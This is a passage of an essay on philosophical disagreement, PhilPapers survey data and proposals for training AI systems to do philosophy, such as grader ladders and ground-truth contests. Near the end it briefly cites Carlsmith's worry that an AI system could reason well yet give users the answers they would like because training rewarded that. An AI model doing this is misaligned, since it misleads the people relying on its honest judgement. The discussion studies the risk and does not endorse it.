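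Practising on everyday theories may also leave philosophers in what Hogarth would call a wicked environment. Someone with mice in the basement can learn that one hole explains them better than three. It's hard to say whether that lesson also applies to the number of conditions in a definition of knowledge, and no outcome would show philosophers if it didn't.

Philosophers also have to weigh the theoretical virtues against other evidence. Most reject the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, despite the simplicity that Weatherson counted in its favour, and many dualists would agree that physicalism is simpler than their own view. Even if philosophers could measure simplicity exactly, they would still have to decide how much a simpler theory may leave unexplained.

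### Telling who is reliable

Even if Bach's account is right, few people could use it. A novice can hear that Hubert Laws plays the flute well, but Bach accepts that picking out the reliable philosophers is "fraught with difficulty and inevitably controversial". People who could recognise the better theories wouldn't need to identify the experts, and everybody else would have to rely on the profession's opinion. Mizrahi raises a similar objection to the suggestion that some people are born with good philosophical intuition. If we identify them by their agreement with professional philosophers, we can't use them to show that professional philosophers are right.

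A philosopher can't easily tell whether she belongs to the reliable group either. Rini makes this point about the order experiments, where most philosophers may have been unaffected by order, but each has to wonder whether she was one of the others. Confidence helps little, since the participants who reported stable opinions did no better.

People differ in how well they judge everyday explanations, and researchers can measure this using questions with known answers. If philosophers who did well on such questions tended to accept the same philosophical theories, while those who did badly accepted a wider range, that would be some evidence that the skill Bach describes also works in philosophy. It wouldn't be conclusive, since the better judges might agree only because they share a temperament or a teacher.

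Bach thinks that reliable philosophers probably couldn't say how they recognise a good theory. If they could, programmers could build the standard into a machine and use it to resolve philosophers' disputes. Paul Thagard made a start in 1989 with ECHO, a program that estimates how well a set of explanations hangs together, and philosophers still disagree. The continued disagreement doesn't surprise Bach, who would expect it if some philosophers had a skill they couldn't put into words, but we would also expect it if nobody had the skill.

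## Whether slow convergence shows that the feedback is weak

Philosophers may disagree so much because, as Bach thinks, only some of them have learned to recognise good theories. Another possibility is that their training never corrects mistaken conclusions, so each generation passes its mistakes on to the next. Many people find this second explanation obvious, since philosophers still argue about questions that Plato raised. Two large surveys now give better evidence of how much philosophers disagree.

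### What philosophers believe

In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments for their views on 30 questions, and 931 replied (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014). Most of the departments were in English-speaking countries, and the list favoured analytic philosophy, the tradition of Gettier, Quine and Lewis. In 2020 they ran a larger survey, with up to 100 questions (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers who teach in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 completed it.

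The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer in 2020. The rest gave some other response. People could choose more than one answer.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside our minds that we know about? | Yes, 80 | It is mental, 7; we can't know, 5 |
| Does God exist? | No, 67 | Yes, 19 |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes, 62 | No, 26 |
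| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if the past fixes our acts, 59 | Yes, because it doesn't, 19; no, 11 |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52 | No, 32 |
| Do abstract things such as numbers exist? | No, 42 | Yes, 38 |
| What is central to ethics? | Good character, 37 | Duties, 32; consequences, 31 |
| What is knowledge? | Some other analysis, 32 | It has no analysis, 31; justified true belief, 24 |

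Splits like these limit how often philosophers can be right. Abstract things either exist or they don't, so unless some third answer is true, at least 58 per cent of respondents did not pick the right answer.

Only 23 per cent of those invited took part in the 2020 survey, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half. When Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers by specialism and gender, few figures changed by more than 3 points, but respondents may differ from non-respondents in unrecorded ways.

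"Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey" compares the 2009 answers with those from 100 similar departments in 2020. The share of physicalists rose from 56.5 to 57.4 per cent and that of atheists from 72.8 to 74.2, while the share who believe in abstract objects fell from 39.3 to 37.2. After adjusting for an increase in "other" answers, the largest shift was on whether the standard for knowing something changes with the conversation. The share who said it stays the same fell from 31 to 21 per cent.

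Their figures also show little overall convergence among philosophers. Among people who chose one of the listed answers, the leading answer's share rose on 15 of the 29 questions compared and fell on 14. The average change was a rise of about half a percentage point in eleven years. People who took both surveys mostly changed their views little, and the changes didn't always bring them closer together. For example, the share who would switch the trolley fell from 75 to 67 per cent.

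Specialists often answer differently from other philosophers, but they don't always agree more with each other. Among those who chose a listed answer, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of everyone else. Three quarters of decision theorists gave the same answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has probably predicted your choice, while other philosophers were split almost evenly. But only 54 per cent of logicians accepted classical logic, the standard system, compared with 73 per cent of non-specialists. Bourget and Chalmers point out that we can't tell from these figures whether studying a subject changes people's views or their views lead them to study it. In the philosophy of religion, it seems likely that much of the gap comes from people's views leading them to the subject.

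### Chalmers's argument and Stoljar's reply

Chalmers used the first survey in a 2015 paper to argue that philosophers have not converged much on the truth about the big questions. The argument doesn't require knowing the truth, because philosophers who had converged on it would largely agree with each other, and the survey shows that they disagree widely. He accepted that they have made other kinds of progress, such as finding new arguments and distinctions.

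He also suggested that arguments rarely produce agreement in philosophy because an argument for a strong conclusion usually has a premise that opponents can deny without accepting anything too implausible. For example, one argument for dualism relies on the possibility of beings that are physically like us but have no experience. In 2020, 16 per cent of respondents said we can't conceive of such beings, 37 per cent said we can but that they are impossible, and 24 per cent said they are possible. Physicalists can see from the argument that they must deny one of its premises, and most seem content to do so.

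Daniel Stoljar is more hopeful. In a 2017 book, he argued that philosophers have answered many of their questions, and that pessimists overlook this because they mistake a topic for a question. The relation between mind and body is a topic. Philosophers in each period have worked on particular questions within it, answered some, and moved on to others. So a modern discussion of the mind can look like a continuation of an old one when it addresses a different question.

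For example, Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, and he took people's ability to do this as a sign that they have immaterial minds. Chatbots now reply sensibly to a very wide range of remarks, so dualists have to rely on other arguments. That is progress on a question Descartes cared about, though engineers made most of it. A pessimist can add that answering these smaller questions hasn't settled whether the mind is physical.

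Philosophers disagree about how much progress philosophy has made. In the 2020 survey, 47 per cent said a little, 42 per cent said a lot, and 4 per cent said none.

### The inference to weak feedback

The inference from slow convergence to weak feedback has two premises:

1. If feedback taught philosophers to tell true answers from false ones, they would come to agree on the big questions.
2. They have not come to agree on them.

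It follows that their feedback doesn't teach them this. Stoljar's reply weakens the second premise a little, but the first is more doubtful, because something other than weak feedback might keep well-taught philosophers from agreeing. Slow convergence is evidence of weak feedback only to the extent that we wouldn't expect it with strong feedback too.

### Solved questions leave the field

Physics, biology and linguistics were once parts of philosophy, and Newton called his book on gravity *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. Bertrand Russell observed in 1912 that people stop calling a subject philosophy once they can have definite knowledge of it. If so, philosophy will always look unsuccessful, because people no longer count its successes as philosophy. To judge how well philosophers have done, we would have to include the subjects that split off.

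*Understanding philosophy* (Hannon and Nguyen, 2022) retells a fable by Eric Dietrich in which Aristotle visits a modern university. The physics lectures astonish him, but in ethics and metaphysics he hears professors arguing about matters he already knows. Dietrich means this to show that philosophy hasn't progressed. But Aristotle lectured on physics too, so he would have seen enormous progress in part of his own subject, which universities now teach in a separate department.

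This explains why the remaining questions are hard, but it is a weaker rival to the weak-feedback explanation than it first appears. Questions often left philosophy because someone had found a new way to check the answers, which supports the view that philosophers lacked good feedback on them until then. Astronomers, for example, learned what stars are made of by analysing their light, and discussion alone could not have told them. Formal logic is a better example for philosophy's defenders, since philosophers such as Gottlob Frege did much to create it, but they had proofs to check.

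The fact that solved questions leave philosophy also doesn't explain why philosophers take sides on the ones that remain. In 2020, 84 per cent of respondents to the question about the mind leaned towards physicalism or its denial, but we might expect people who knew they were looking at a selection of unusually hard questions to say they were undecided.

### Rewards for disagreeing

Journals want original papers, and it is hard to write one that defends the majority view for the usual reasons. Philosophers who hold that view may therefore publish less about it than those who reject it. Ross's *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a 2026 draft for the Aristotelian Society, mentions in passing the possibility that academic philosophy rewards disagreement.

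One survey result fits this explanation. Alongside their 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers from the same departments to guess how their colleagues had answered, and 216 did. On 19 of the 30 questions, they underestimated how many people held the majority view. For example, they guessed that 67 per cent of those who took a side were scientific realists, when the figure was 87 per cent. Scientific realists think that scientific theories describe the world more or less as it is. If dissenters write more than their share of papers, readers will underestimate the majority. But people who are unsure also tend to guess near the middle, which could produce the same pattern.

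Publication incentives alone can't explain why respondents to the survey disagreed. They answered anonymously unless they chose otherwise, and disagreeing didn't earn them a publication. A philosopher might come to believe a view because she has spent years defending it in print, but good feedback should have corrected a belief that didn't come from the evidence.

Mathematicians also get credit for novelty, yet they agree about nearly all their published theorems. A surprising but false proof earns little lasting credit, because somebody will usually find the error. Rewards for novelty produce lasting disagreement only where colleagues can't show that the novel claim is false. The incentive probably adds to disagreement in philosophy, but it can do so only if feedback is weak.

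### Dividing the work without sharing the results

Ross finds it odd that philosophers divide big questions into small ones, as scientists do, yet are expected to work out the answers for themselves. Someone who thinks that right acts are those with the best consequences must ask which consequences matter, then what makes a life go well, then whether a pleasure counts if the person is deceived about its source. Thousands of papers address questions like these, but philosophers are not expected to take their conclusions as given and build on them, as physicists would with a respected laboratory's results.

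So even if each small group of philosophers answered its own question correctly, perhaps nobody would combine the answers. Every reader would have to work through every argument again, and no one has time to read more than a small part of what is published. Philosophers do adopt each other's ideas, as they did with Gettier's cases, but they do so by seeing for themselves that the cases are convincing, which takes more effort than accepting a colleague's word.

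Ross thinks it is often reasonable to rely on colleagues who share one's starting points. A voting theorist can trust that a colleague has proved a result from axioms that both accept. Researchers who agree that only welfare matters morally can rely on each other's analyses of a health programme. He argues that groups like these might come to know the answer to a big question while the rest of the profession still disagrees. Similarly, a schoolchild who happens to have good science lessons knows what she has learned, even though she might easily have gone to a school that taught creationism.

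But rival groups reach incompatible answers, so most of them must be wrong. Ross accepts that a typical philosopher is probably working for a mistaken programme, but offers the consolation that her work may still help someone else get things right. From the outside, we can't tell which group, if any, is right. So this account explains well how some philosophers could know the answers while the profession stays divided, much as Bach's does for individuals, but it gives no reason to think that any group does know them.

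Philosophers' refusal to rely on colleagues may be a result of disagreement as well as a cause of it. If two equally good experts give opposite answers, believing one over the other would be arbitrary. Philosophers might rely on their colleagues' results more, as physicists do, if they could see that those results held up. Ross makes an argument about what is reasonable and doesn't measure how often philosophers use each other's findings, so it is hard to say how much disagreement the refusal explains.

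### Understanding as the aim

Hannon and Nguyen argue that philosophy's main intellectual aim is understanding, so the search for settled answers is the wrong standard. Understanding means grasping how things fit together and being able to use that grasp. A young child who is told that faulty wiring burned down his house can know this without understanding how wiring could cause a fire. A person who understands something can explain it in her own words and say what would have happened if things had been different.

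Unlike knowledge, understanding can't be passed on just by telling someone something, which would explain why philosophers don't defer to each other. Hannon and Nguyen also think that someone can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about it, and that different people may reach understanding by routes that are hard to reconcile. If so, the physicalist and the dualist might both understand the mind better than a novice does, though at least one of them is wrong about what it is.

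They cite David Lewis's observation that hiring committees hardly ever ask whether a candidate's views are true. That would be strange if the profession mainly wanted true answers, but it makes sense if committees want someone who understands the issues and can help others understand them. The 2020 survey also gives the idea some support. Asked what philosophy's most important aim is, 56 per cent of respondents included understanding and 42 per cent included truth or knowledge.

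Chalmers had argued the opposite, because most philosophers, or at least most analytic ones, put forward claims as true and argue for them. The two positions are closer than they look, because people usually try to understand something by working out what is true about it. Eighteenth-century chemists who explained fire as the release of a substance called phlogiston could answer many questions about what would burn and when, but chemists now say they misunderstood fire, because phlogiston does not exist.

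The inference about feedback also mostly still holds if philosophers aim at understanding rather than correct answers. That aim may mean they aren't failing at their job, but a developer who wants an AI system to say whether the mind is physical still needs to know whether philosophical training helps people answer correctly. Understanding is easier to check in one way, since a teacher can ask a student what follows from a theory or how it handles a new case, and the answer is often clearly right or wrong.

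### Questions without answers

Some philosophical questions may have no answer, and others may have one that nobody could find. There may be no fact about exactly how many grains make a heap, for example, because nobody has given the word so precise a meaning. By contrast, Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, but nobody will ever know which.

The second possibility seems more plausible for some of the survey's questions than for others. One asked whether a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy from new matter. In 2020, 35 per cent said that she survives and 40 per cent that she dies. The two sides could agree about every atom, memory and experience and still disagree about whether she survives, so perhaps they are only describing the same case differently. This is much harder to say about the question of God, since either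 someone made the world or nobody did.

In 2009 respondents could reject the choice a question offered, for instance by calling the question too unclear or saying there was no fact of the matter. Specialists did so slightly more often than other philosophers, 15.4 per cent of the time compared with 12.2. On whether knowledge comes from experience or reason, 39 per cent of specialists rejected the choice. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that such debates may need finer distinctions. If so, some disagreements are less real than they look, but the questions may still have answers.

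Unanswerable questions also can't fully explain slow convergence. If a question has no answer, philosophers with good feedback should come to agree that it has none, but they haven't. The claim that a question has no answer is itself a philosophical position, and someone can usually find a reason to reject it.

### Agreeing about what fails

The surveys measure agreement on conclusions, and philosophers might agree about arguments without agreeing about conclusions, as Cooper's raters did on one critique. Consider these three claims:

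- The past and the laws of nature fix everything we do.
- If they fix everything we do, we are never free.
- We are sometimes free.

Almost every philosopher accepts that the three claims can't all be true. In the 2020 survey, the 59 per cent who think we can be free even if the past fixes our acts reject the second claim. The 19 per cent who think we are free because the past doesn't fix our acts reject the first, and the 11 per cent who deny free will reject the third. These figures show three camps, but not that the camps agree on what each must give up.

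Philosophers can also agree that a particular theory is wrong without agreeing on what should replace it. Among the 2020 respondents who chose a listed answer, 80 per cent of epistemologists denied that knowledge is justified true belief, compared with 70 per cent of other philosophers. Gettier has evidently persuaded most specialists. Yet among all respondents, about as many thought knowledge has some other analysis as thought it has none.

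This suggests that feedback in philosophy is better at exposing bad arguments and theories than at showing which surviving theory is true. If so, philosophers who agree on what fails would still be slow to agree on what is right, because so many theories can survive.

In the survey, 80 per cent of respondents also accepted that there is a world outside our minds that we know about, but they disagreed about how best to answer someone who doubts it. The most popular reply, a pragmatic one, got 23 per cent, and another, that such a world best explains our experience, got 22 per cent. Most people believe in the outside world long before they study philosophy, so the respondents' agreement about it can't be the result of good philosophical feedback.

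### Why a thousand judges can count as five

In 2020, 900 respondents favoured physicalism and 556 opposed it. By the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of that size would be overwhelming evidence for physicalism if each respondent had judged independently and was even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Philosophers don't judge independently. They read the same books, learned from teachers who knew each other, and share most of the assumptions of their time. Suppose that *n* judges each give a score equal to the truth plus an error, that the errors are all of the same typical size, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*. Then the average of their scores is as accurate as the average from this many independent judges:

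effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 judges and *r* = 0.2, this gives 1,000 / 200.8, or about five. Ten judges would count as about 3.6, and a million would still count as about five, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. Averaging cancels the judges' individual errors but not the errors they share. A thousand copies of one AI model share nearly all their errors, so they count as little more than one judge.

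If philosophers' errors had that correlation, the vote on physicalism would be worth roughly as much as a vote of three to two. The formula is for averages of scores, so it is only a rough guide to votes between two answers. It also assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, but members of the same school are probably more alike than members of different ones. Choosing judges from different schools can therefore help. Two traditions of 500 people each, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each tradition and none between them, would count as about ten judges instead of five. The 2020 respondents were much less varied than that, since four in five identified as analytic philosophers and more than half worked in the United States.

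The value of 0.2 is invented, and nobody can calculate the real one from a survey. Two judges may agree because they share a mistake or because they are both right, and we would need to know the truth to tell which. We can, however, look for agreement between people who had little chance to influence each other. In the eighth century, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a man who walks towards a mirage for water and happens to find water under a rock on that spot. Dharmottara denied that the man had known there was water there. About 1,200 years later, Gettier's readers reached the same verdict on similar cases. Their agreement with Dharmottara is better evidence for the verdict than another thousand votes from their own students would be.

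### Agreement that comes too easily

A field with weak feedback can also converge quickly if its members copy each other. Suppose philosophers announce their verdicts on a new argument one after another, and each person's own judgement has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Everyone gives each earlier verdict the same weight as her own judgement. If the first two people agree, the third should join them even if she privately disagrees, since two judgements outweigh one. Everybody after her is in the same position, so no later verdict adds information.

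The first two people are both right 36 per cent of the time and both wrong 16 per cent of the time. Otherwise their verdicts cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong verdict in 16 out of 52 cases, or 31 per cent, and it nearly always settles within ten people. If 101 people voted without hearing each other, the majority would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Anyone who judged the groups by speed of convergence would prefer the one that is wrong far more often.

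Real philosophers argue for their views as well as announcing them, so they can recover from a bad start, but they do respond to what they think others believe. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that a community's received wisdom depends less on what most people believe than on what most people think most people believe. Their respondents guessed that colleagues were evenly split over whether some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean, the idea Quine attacked, but 71 per cent of those who took a side accepted it. A philosopher who also accepted it might leave it out of a paper because she expected most readers to reject it, even though the paper would be weaker by her own standards. Her readers would then see one more paper that does without the idea.

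Philosophers have sometimes abandoned a view fairly quickly. Idealism, the theory that reality is fundamentally mental, dominated British philosophy at the end of the nineteenth century, and Ross notes that it continued to shape many debates into the 1950s. By 2020 only 7 per cent of survey respondents accepted it or leaned towards it. Critics argued against idealism, but a generation of students also learned from their teachers that it was out of date. We can't tell from the decline alone how much each contributed.

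### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could start by collecting philosophy examination papers from around 1900, which would include questions that have since moved to other fields or been dropped. They could ask specialists which questions now have answers and how people found them. If philosophers settled many of them by argument alone, their feedback is better than the surveys suggest. If nearly every answer came from a new instrument, experiment or method of proof, the departure of solved questions is further evidence that philosophers' own feedback is weak.

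Researchers could test whether the rewards for disagreeing keep philosophers apart by following retired philosophers who still read the literature, since they have little left to gain from those rewards. If careers were the obstacle, their views should move closer together. If Ross's explanation is right, people in a research programme who share starting points and rely on each other's findings should agree more and more about the small questions they work on. If they remain as divided on those questions as the profession is on the large ones, a lack of trust between colleagues isn't the main problem.

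Hannon and Nguyen's account predicts that training improves understanding even where it doesn't change anyone's mind. Researchers could ask physicalists to write a defence of dualism, mix it with defences by real dualists, and see whether dualists can pick it out. If physicalists get better at this during a doctorate, their feedback is teaching them something that the surveys don't measure. For questions that have no answer, researchers could look for a growing share of specialists who say so, which the survey already lets them do.

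Researchers could also give the same argument to philosophers from traditions that have had little contact, and ask them to name its worst fault before they discuss it. If they name the same fault, copying can't explain the agreement. If they agree about faults but still disagree about conclusions, that would be good evidence that philosophical feedback teaches people to criticise arguments but not to choose between the theories that survive criticism.

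The most direct test would use philosophical claims that later became checkable, such as Descartes's claim about machines and the assumption that ordinary people share philosophers' verdicts on cases like Gettier's. Researchers could collect many such claims, record who accepted and who rejected them before anyone could check, and see whether trained philosophers did better than educated people of the same period. They would have to include claims that turned out to be true, because people remember the embarrassing mistakes better. Claims that become checkable may also be easier than the rest, so a good record on them would be some evidence that philosophers judge the others well, but a poor record would be stronger evidence that they don't.

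## Combining the feedback loops to train AI systems

Developers who copy one of philosophy's feedback loops also copy its faults, such as a supervisor's dislikes or the views that voters already hold. Some people have proposed combining the loops, for instance by having each generation of AI systems grade the next, or by finding out which ways of reasoning work on checkable questions before applying them to questions that can't be checked. Some expect no special method to be necessary, because a sufficiently intelligent system will be a good philosopher anyway.

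### A ladder of graders

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a ladder of evaluators. Professional philosophers grade AI systems on their philosophy, and developers adjust the systems to earn better grades. If philosophers can recognise work better than their own, this should produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Each generation of systems then grades the next.

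Graders are supposed to reward skill, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. A dualist should give a physicalist's essay full marks if the reasoning deserves them. Bentham's Bulldog makes an exception for conclusions as bad as a flat Earth, since the reasoning behind them must have gone wrong. But philosophers who find each other's conclusions absurd will disagree about which conclusions are that bad. Lewis's claim that every possible world is real would be a hard case.

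The ladder works only if people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work is much easier to admire than to equal. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Many mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found, but checking that a chess move is the best one is about as hard as finding it, because both require working through the opponent's replies.

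Some philosophical work is easier to check than to produce, and some may not be. Once somebody has thought of the miserable poker player, anyone can see that he is a counterexample. But to judge whether a theory of knowledge is better than its rivals, a grader has to anticipate objections that nobody has raised yet, which may take as much skill as inventing the theory. Readers of Parfit know his reputation and can read forty years of replies to him, while a philosopher grading a new essay by an AI system has only the essay. If it is good in a way she hasn't learned to notice, it may look odd to her.

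An AI model can sometimes outperform a weaker model that trains it. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, many of them wrong. On a range of language tasks GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, though worse than when it learned from correct answers. GPT-4 already had most of the ability, and mainly learned from the flawed answers which task to do. The gains were much smaller when GPT-4 had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to grading essays.

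Even a ladder with no errors would produce only skill in argument. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that perfect defenders of duty-based ethics and consequentialism might argue equally well, but hopes that enough competence would let a system see which is right, as competence in biology lets people see that evolution happened. But biologists also had evidence from fossils and the distribution of species, so they weren't relying on skill in argument alone.

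### How errors add up

Each generation on the ladder learns what good philosophy is from the one before, so it inherits that generation's mistakes and adds its own. To use invented numbers, suppose the correlation between a generation's judgments and true quality is 90 per cent of the previous generation's. After ten generations, about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of the original correlation would be left. If the philosophers who started the ladder had a correlation of 0.6, the tenth generation's would be about 0.2.

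Much less is lost if each generation learns from many graders who make different mistakes, because those mistakes cancel out. The table applies the formula for correlated judges to the same example.

| Graders in each generation | Correlation left after ten generations (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One | 35 |
| 25 with unrelated errors | 95 |
| 25 whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 | 77 |
| 25 identical copies of one model | 35 |

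Identical copies are the easiest graders for a developer to add, but they don't help. Adding graders also doesn't correct a drift that they all share. If each generation of graders favors slightly longer essays than the last, the tenth will favor very long ones.

Human philosophers also form a ladder, with some eighty generations of teachers and students between Socrates and today's professors. If each generation had lost 10 per cent of the correlation it inherited, about 0.02 per cent of the original would remain. So if philosophers can still tell a good argument from a bad one, students must do more than copy their teachers. They go back to the old texts, think about the cases for themselves and, like Grice, sometimes find mistakes in what they were taught.

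Developers could build something similar into an AI ladder by giving every generation some tests that don't come from the one below, such as formal proofs, arguments with planted faults, and grades from new panels of human philosophers. Errors can't build up through a test that starts afresh each time. But the proofs and planted faults test procedural expertise, and the panels have the same limits as other human graders.

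Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several different models and trusting them on subjects where they agree. This would help more if the models had learned from different sources, but companies train their models on much the same books and web pages, so a mistake that most philosophers have made in print is likely to turn up in all the models.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its results

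Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run effects of advanced AI, has proposed using ground truth where it exists. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan and describes it as follows. Developers train several very capable systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", a set of broad rules for forming beliefs. The rules might give intuitions a lot of weight or very little, and might favor simple theories that fit the data roughly or complicated ones that fit closely. The developers test which systems do best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask those systems the questions that have no ground truth.

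Shulman's contest has an advantage over the ladder because flattery can't change a weather record. The contest also resembles Bach's account of how philosophers could become reliable, in which people learn what good explanations have in common by solving everyday puzzles, such as mice in the basement. Shulman's plan would do this deliberately, with millions of puzzles, and record which rules worked.

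It depends on good method carrying over from checkable questions to the others. There is some reason to expect this, since spotting a contradiction or noticing a neglected alternative helps in any subject. But the rules that philosophers dispute may not affect the contest. Suppose two systems follow the same rules, except that one lets a firm judgement about an imagined case overrule a tidy theory and the other doesn't. Their weather forecasts will be equally good, because no forecast depends on whether Smith has knowledge in the coin case. Yet one system will say that knowledge is more than justified true belief, while the other may side with Weatherson, and the results won't help developers choose between them.

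Other rules will affect the contest, but for reasons that may not apply in philosophy. For example, systems that favour simple theories should forecast well, but that doesn't show that simpler theories about minds or morals are more likely to be true, because there is nothing to forecast there.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan could fail in this way, and that getting morality right may require the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning. The blogger hopes that advanced systems would also have better intuitions, because they wouldn't share human biases such as failing to grasp how much worse a large disaster is than a small one. That seems plausible for biases that affect answers to checkable questions. But a biased intuition about whether a perfect copy of a person is the same person would never lower a system's score.

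The little evidence on transfer is discouraging. Extended reasoning, which developers probably train mainly on mathematics and programming, hardly improved models' ratings of critiques. Many gifted scientists have also written poor philosophy, although that assessment itself depends on someone's judgment of philosophy. Developers could make the contest more relevant by adding questions that philosophers debated before anyone could check the answers, and perhaps philosophical questions on which nearly everyone agrees. If they used questions with near-universal agreement, though, they would be selecting partly for agreement with the common view.

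Some philosophical questions may also have no answer that every good reasoner would reach. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, asks whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. He isn't sure there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to that case, though people may still care a great deal that it is done in a way they would endorse. If he is right, teaching ethics to an AI system is more like bringing up a child in a culture than like teaching physics. Apprenticeship might then work better than a forecasting contest, which wouldn't pass on the culture.

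### Competence without a special method

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that philosophical skill may come with general intelligence, as it seems to have done in humans. Evolution favoured people who could reason, not people who could solve Newcomb's problem, and their descendants used the same ability on philosophy. Developers would be training for clear thinking much more directly than evolution did, so their systems should do better. The blogger sees about a 60 per cent chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

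Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans already know things they can't check, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with the appearance of great age, and that stars still exist after they recede beyond the observable universe. Few people would deny either claim, but they didn't learn them from philosophy, and the claim about stars follows from well-tested physics.

Another of the blogger's examples is Sleeping Beauty, a real philosophical puzzle. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one third, while some philosophers are just as sure it is one half. At least one side is wrong despite its confidence, so the example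 is weak evidence that intelligent people find the answers.

A system could also reason well from bad starting points. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reflection might make a system's beliefs consistent without making them true. A system with no feelings may also be unable to see why pain is bad. The blogger replies that current models already agree that pointless pain is bad, because they learned from human writing, and that developers could build conscious systems for moral questions if necessary. But the models' agreement shows only that they repeat a human verdict, and building conscious systems for this purpose requires someone to know which systems are conscious, which is an unsolved philosophical question.

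Carlsmith also expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of good philosophy, but worries that they may not use the ability. He sees philosophy partly as a way to decide how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. For example, an AI system trying to be honest will have to work out what honesty requires in situations no human has faced. A system might be able to do this carefully and still give the answer its user would like, if its training rewarded that more.

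Current models have some philosophical ability. Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers as worse than those of doctoral students but better than those of most undergraduates, and Cooper's team found that newer models generally judged critiques better than older ones. The notes to Rob Wiblin's interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, recorded in February 2026, mention "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy". But experts can find a tool useful even if many of its suggestions are bad, because they can discard those. Its usefulness to them doesn't show that its conclusions can be trusted.

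### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai thinks it is dangerous to rely on AI systems becoming good at philosophy, because humans don't understand how humans make philosophical progress. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions for which they have no established method. He thinks it may work on any kind of problem, but is painfully slow. He compares it to a machine that may keep changing its answer and will eventually stop at the right one, though people can't tell whether its current answer is the last.

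If nobody understands the machine, developers might still try to imitate it. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and objections
- evaluating the ones that exist
- changing in response to them, so that one proposes and evaluates differently afterwards

Dai thinks machine learning may capture evaluation fairly easily, and that developers will be tempted to stop there and search for whatever the evaluator rates most highly. The other two activities are harder to learn from data, because there are few examples of people having ideas and the changes happen inside a philosopher's head. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out those two activities would be safe.

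Models have become much better at proposing ideas since 2019. They can produce thousands of objections and counterexamples, though human judges accepted only about a third of the counterexamples that Drucker and Mahowald showed them. It is still unclear how to teach a system to change as Singer did after his lunch with Keshen. Supervisors' comments and successive drafts record a little of this kind of change, which is another reason to collect them.

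Dai also argues that philosophy's methods don't look much like those of science, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. Mathematicians have logic and set theory as a formal account of what they do. Scientists have Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that predicts what comes next using every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, with more weight on shorter programs. He knows of nothing remotely similar for philosophy.

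Philosophy's lack of a formal theory is probably a smaller obstacle than its lack of tests. Scientists made enormous progress for three centuries before Ray Solomonoff published his theory in the 1960s. No computer can carry out his full procedure, and developers don't use it to train models to write software. Those models learn from examples of code and from tests that a program passes or fails. So Dai's worry remains, but mainly because philosophy lacks such tests.

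The lack of tests would also explain why wisdom might fall behind other abilities, a question Dai discussed in his interview with Forethought. If developers improve coding, mathematics and science faster than philosophical judgement, AI systems will create new situations faster than anyone can work out what to do in them. Few people seem to be working on this. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes the views of four people he has talked to about it. One thinks that making AI systems good at philosophy won't be very hard and that they have an idea that should work, but they have been too busy to publish it, so others can't assess it.

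### Philosophy as a science, or as clarification

One reply to Dai is that philosophy is less unusual than he thinks. Williamson regards it as a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from each other. Mathematicians don't run experiments either, and theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) infers that AI systems able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too. Williamson also thinks philosophy progresses through the small contributions of thousands of people, so many copies of a system could divide up the work. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

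Williamson recommends that philosophers prefer precision to profundity, build formal models that make testable predictions, and accept constraints from other fields, according to *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk that partly criticises his approach. A philosopher might, for instance, build a mathematical model of someone who can read a thermometer only to the nearest degree, and work out what that person can know about their own knowledge. An AI system could build hundreds of such models and check every derivation, but people would still have to judge whether what each model describes is knowledge.

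Dai asks in response why people understand philosophy's methods so much less well than those of other sciences, if philosophy is a science like them. Part of the answer may be that questions stop counting as philosophy once someone finds a method for answering them. Williamson could then be right about philosophy over its whole history, while Dai is right about the questions that remain, which are the ones developers would want help with.

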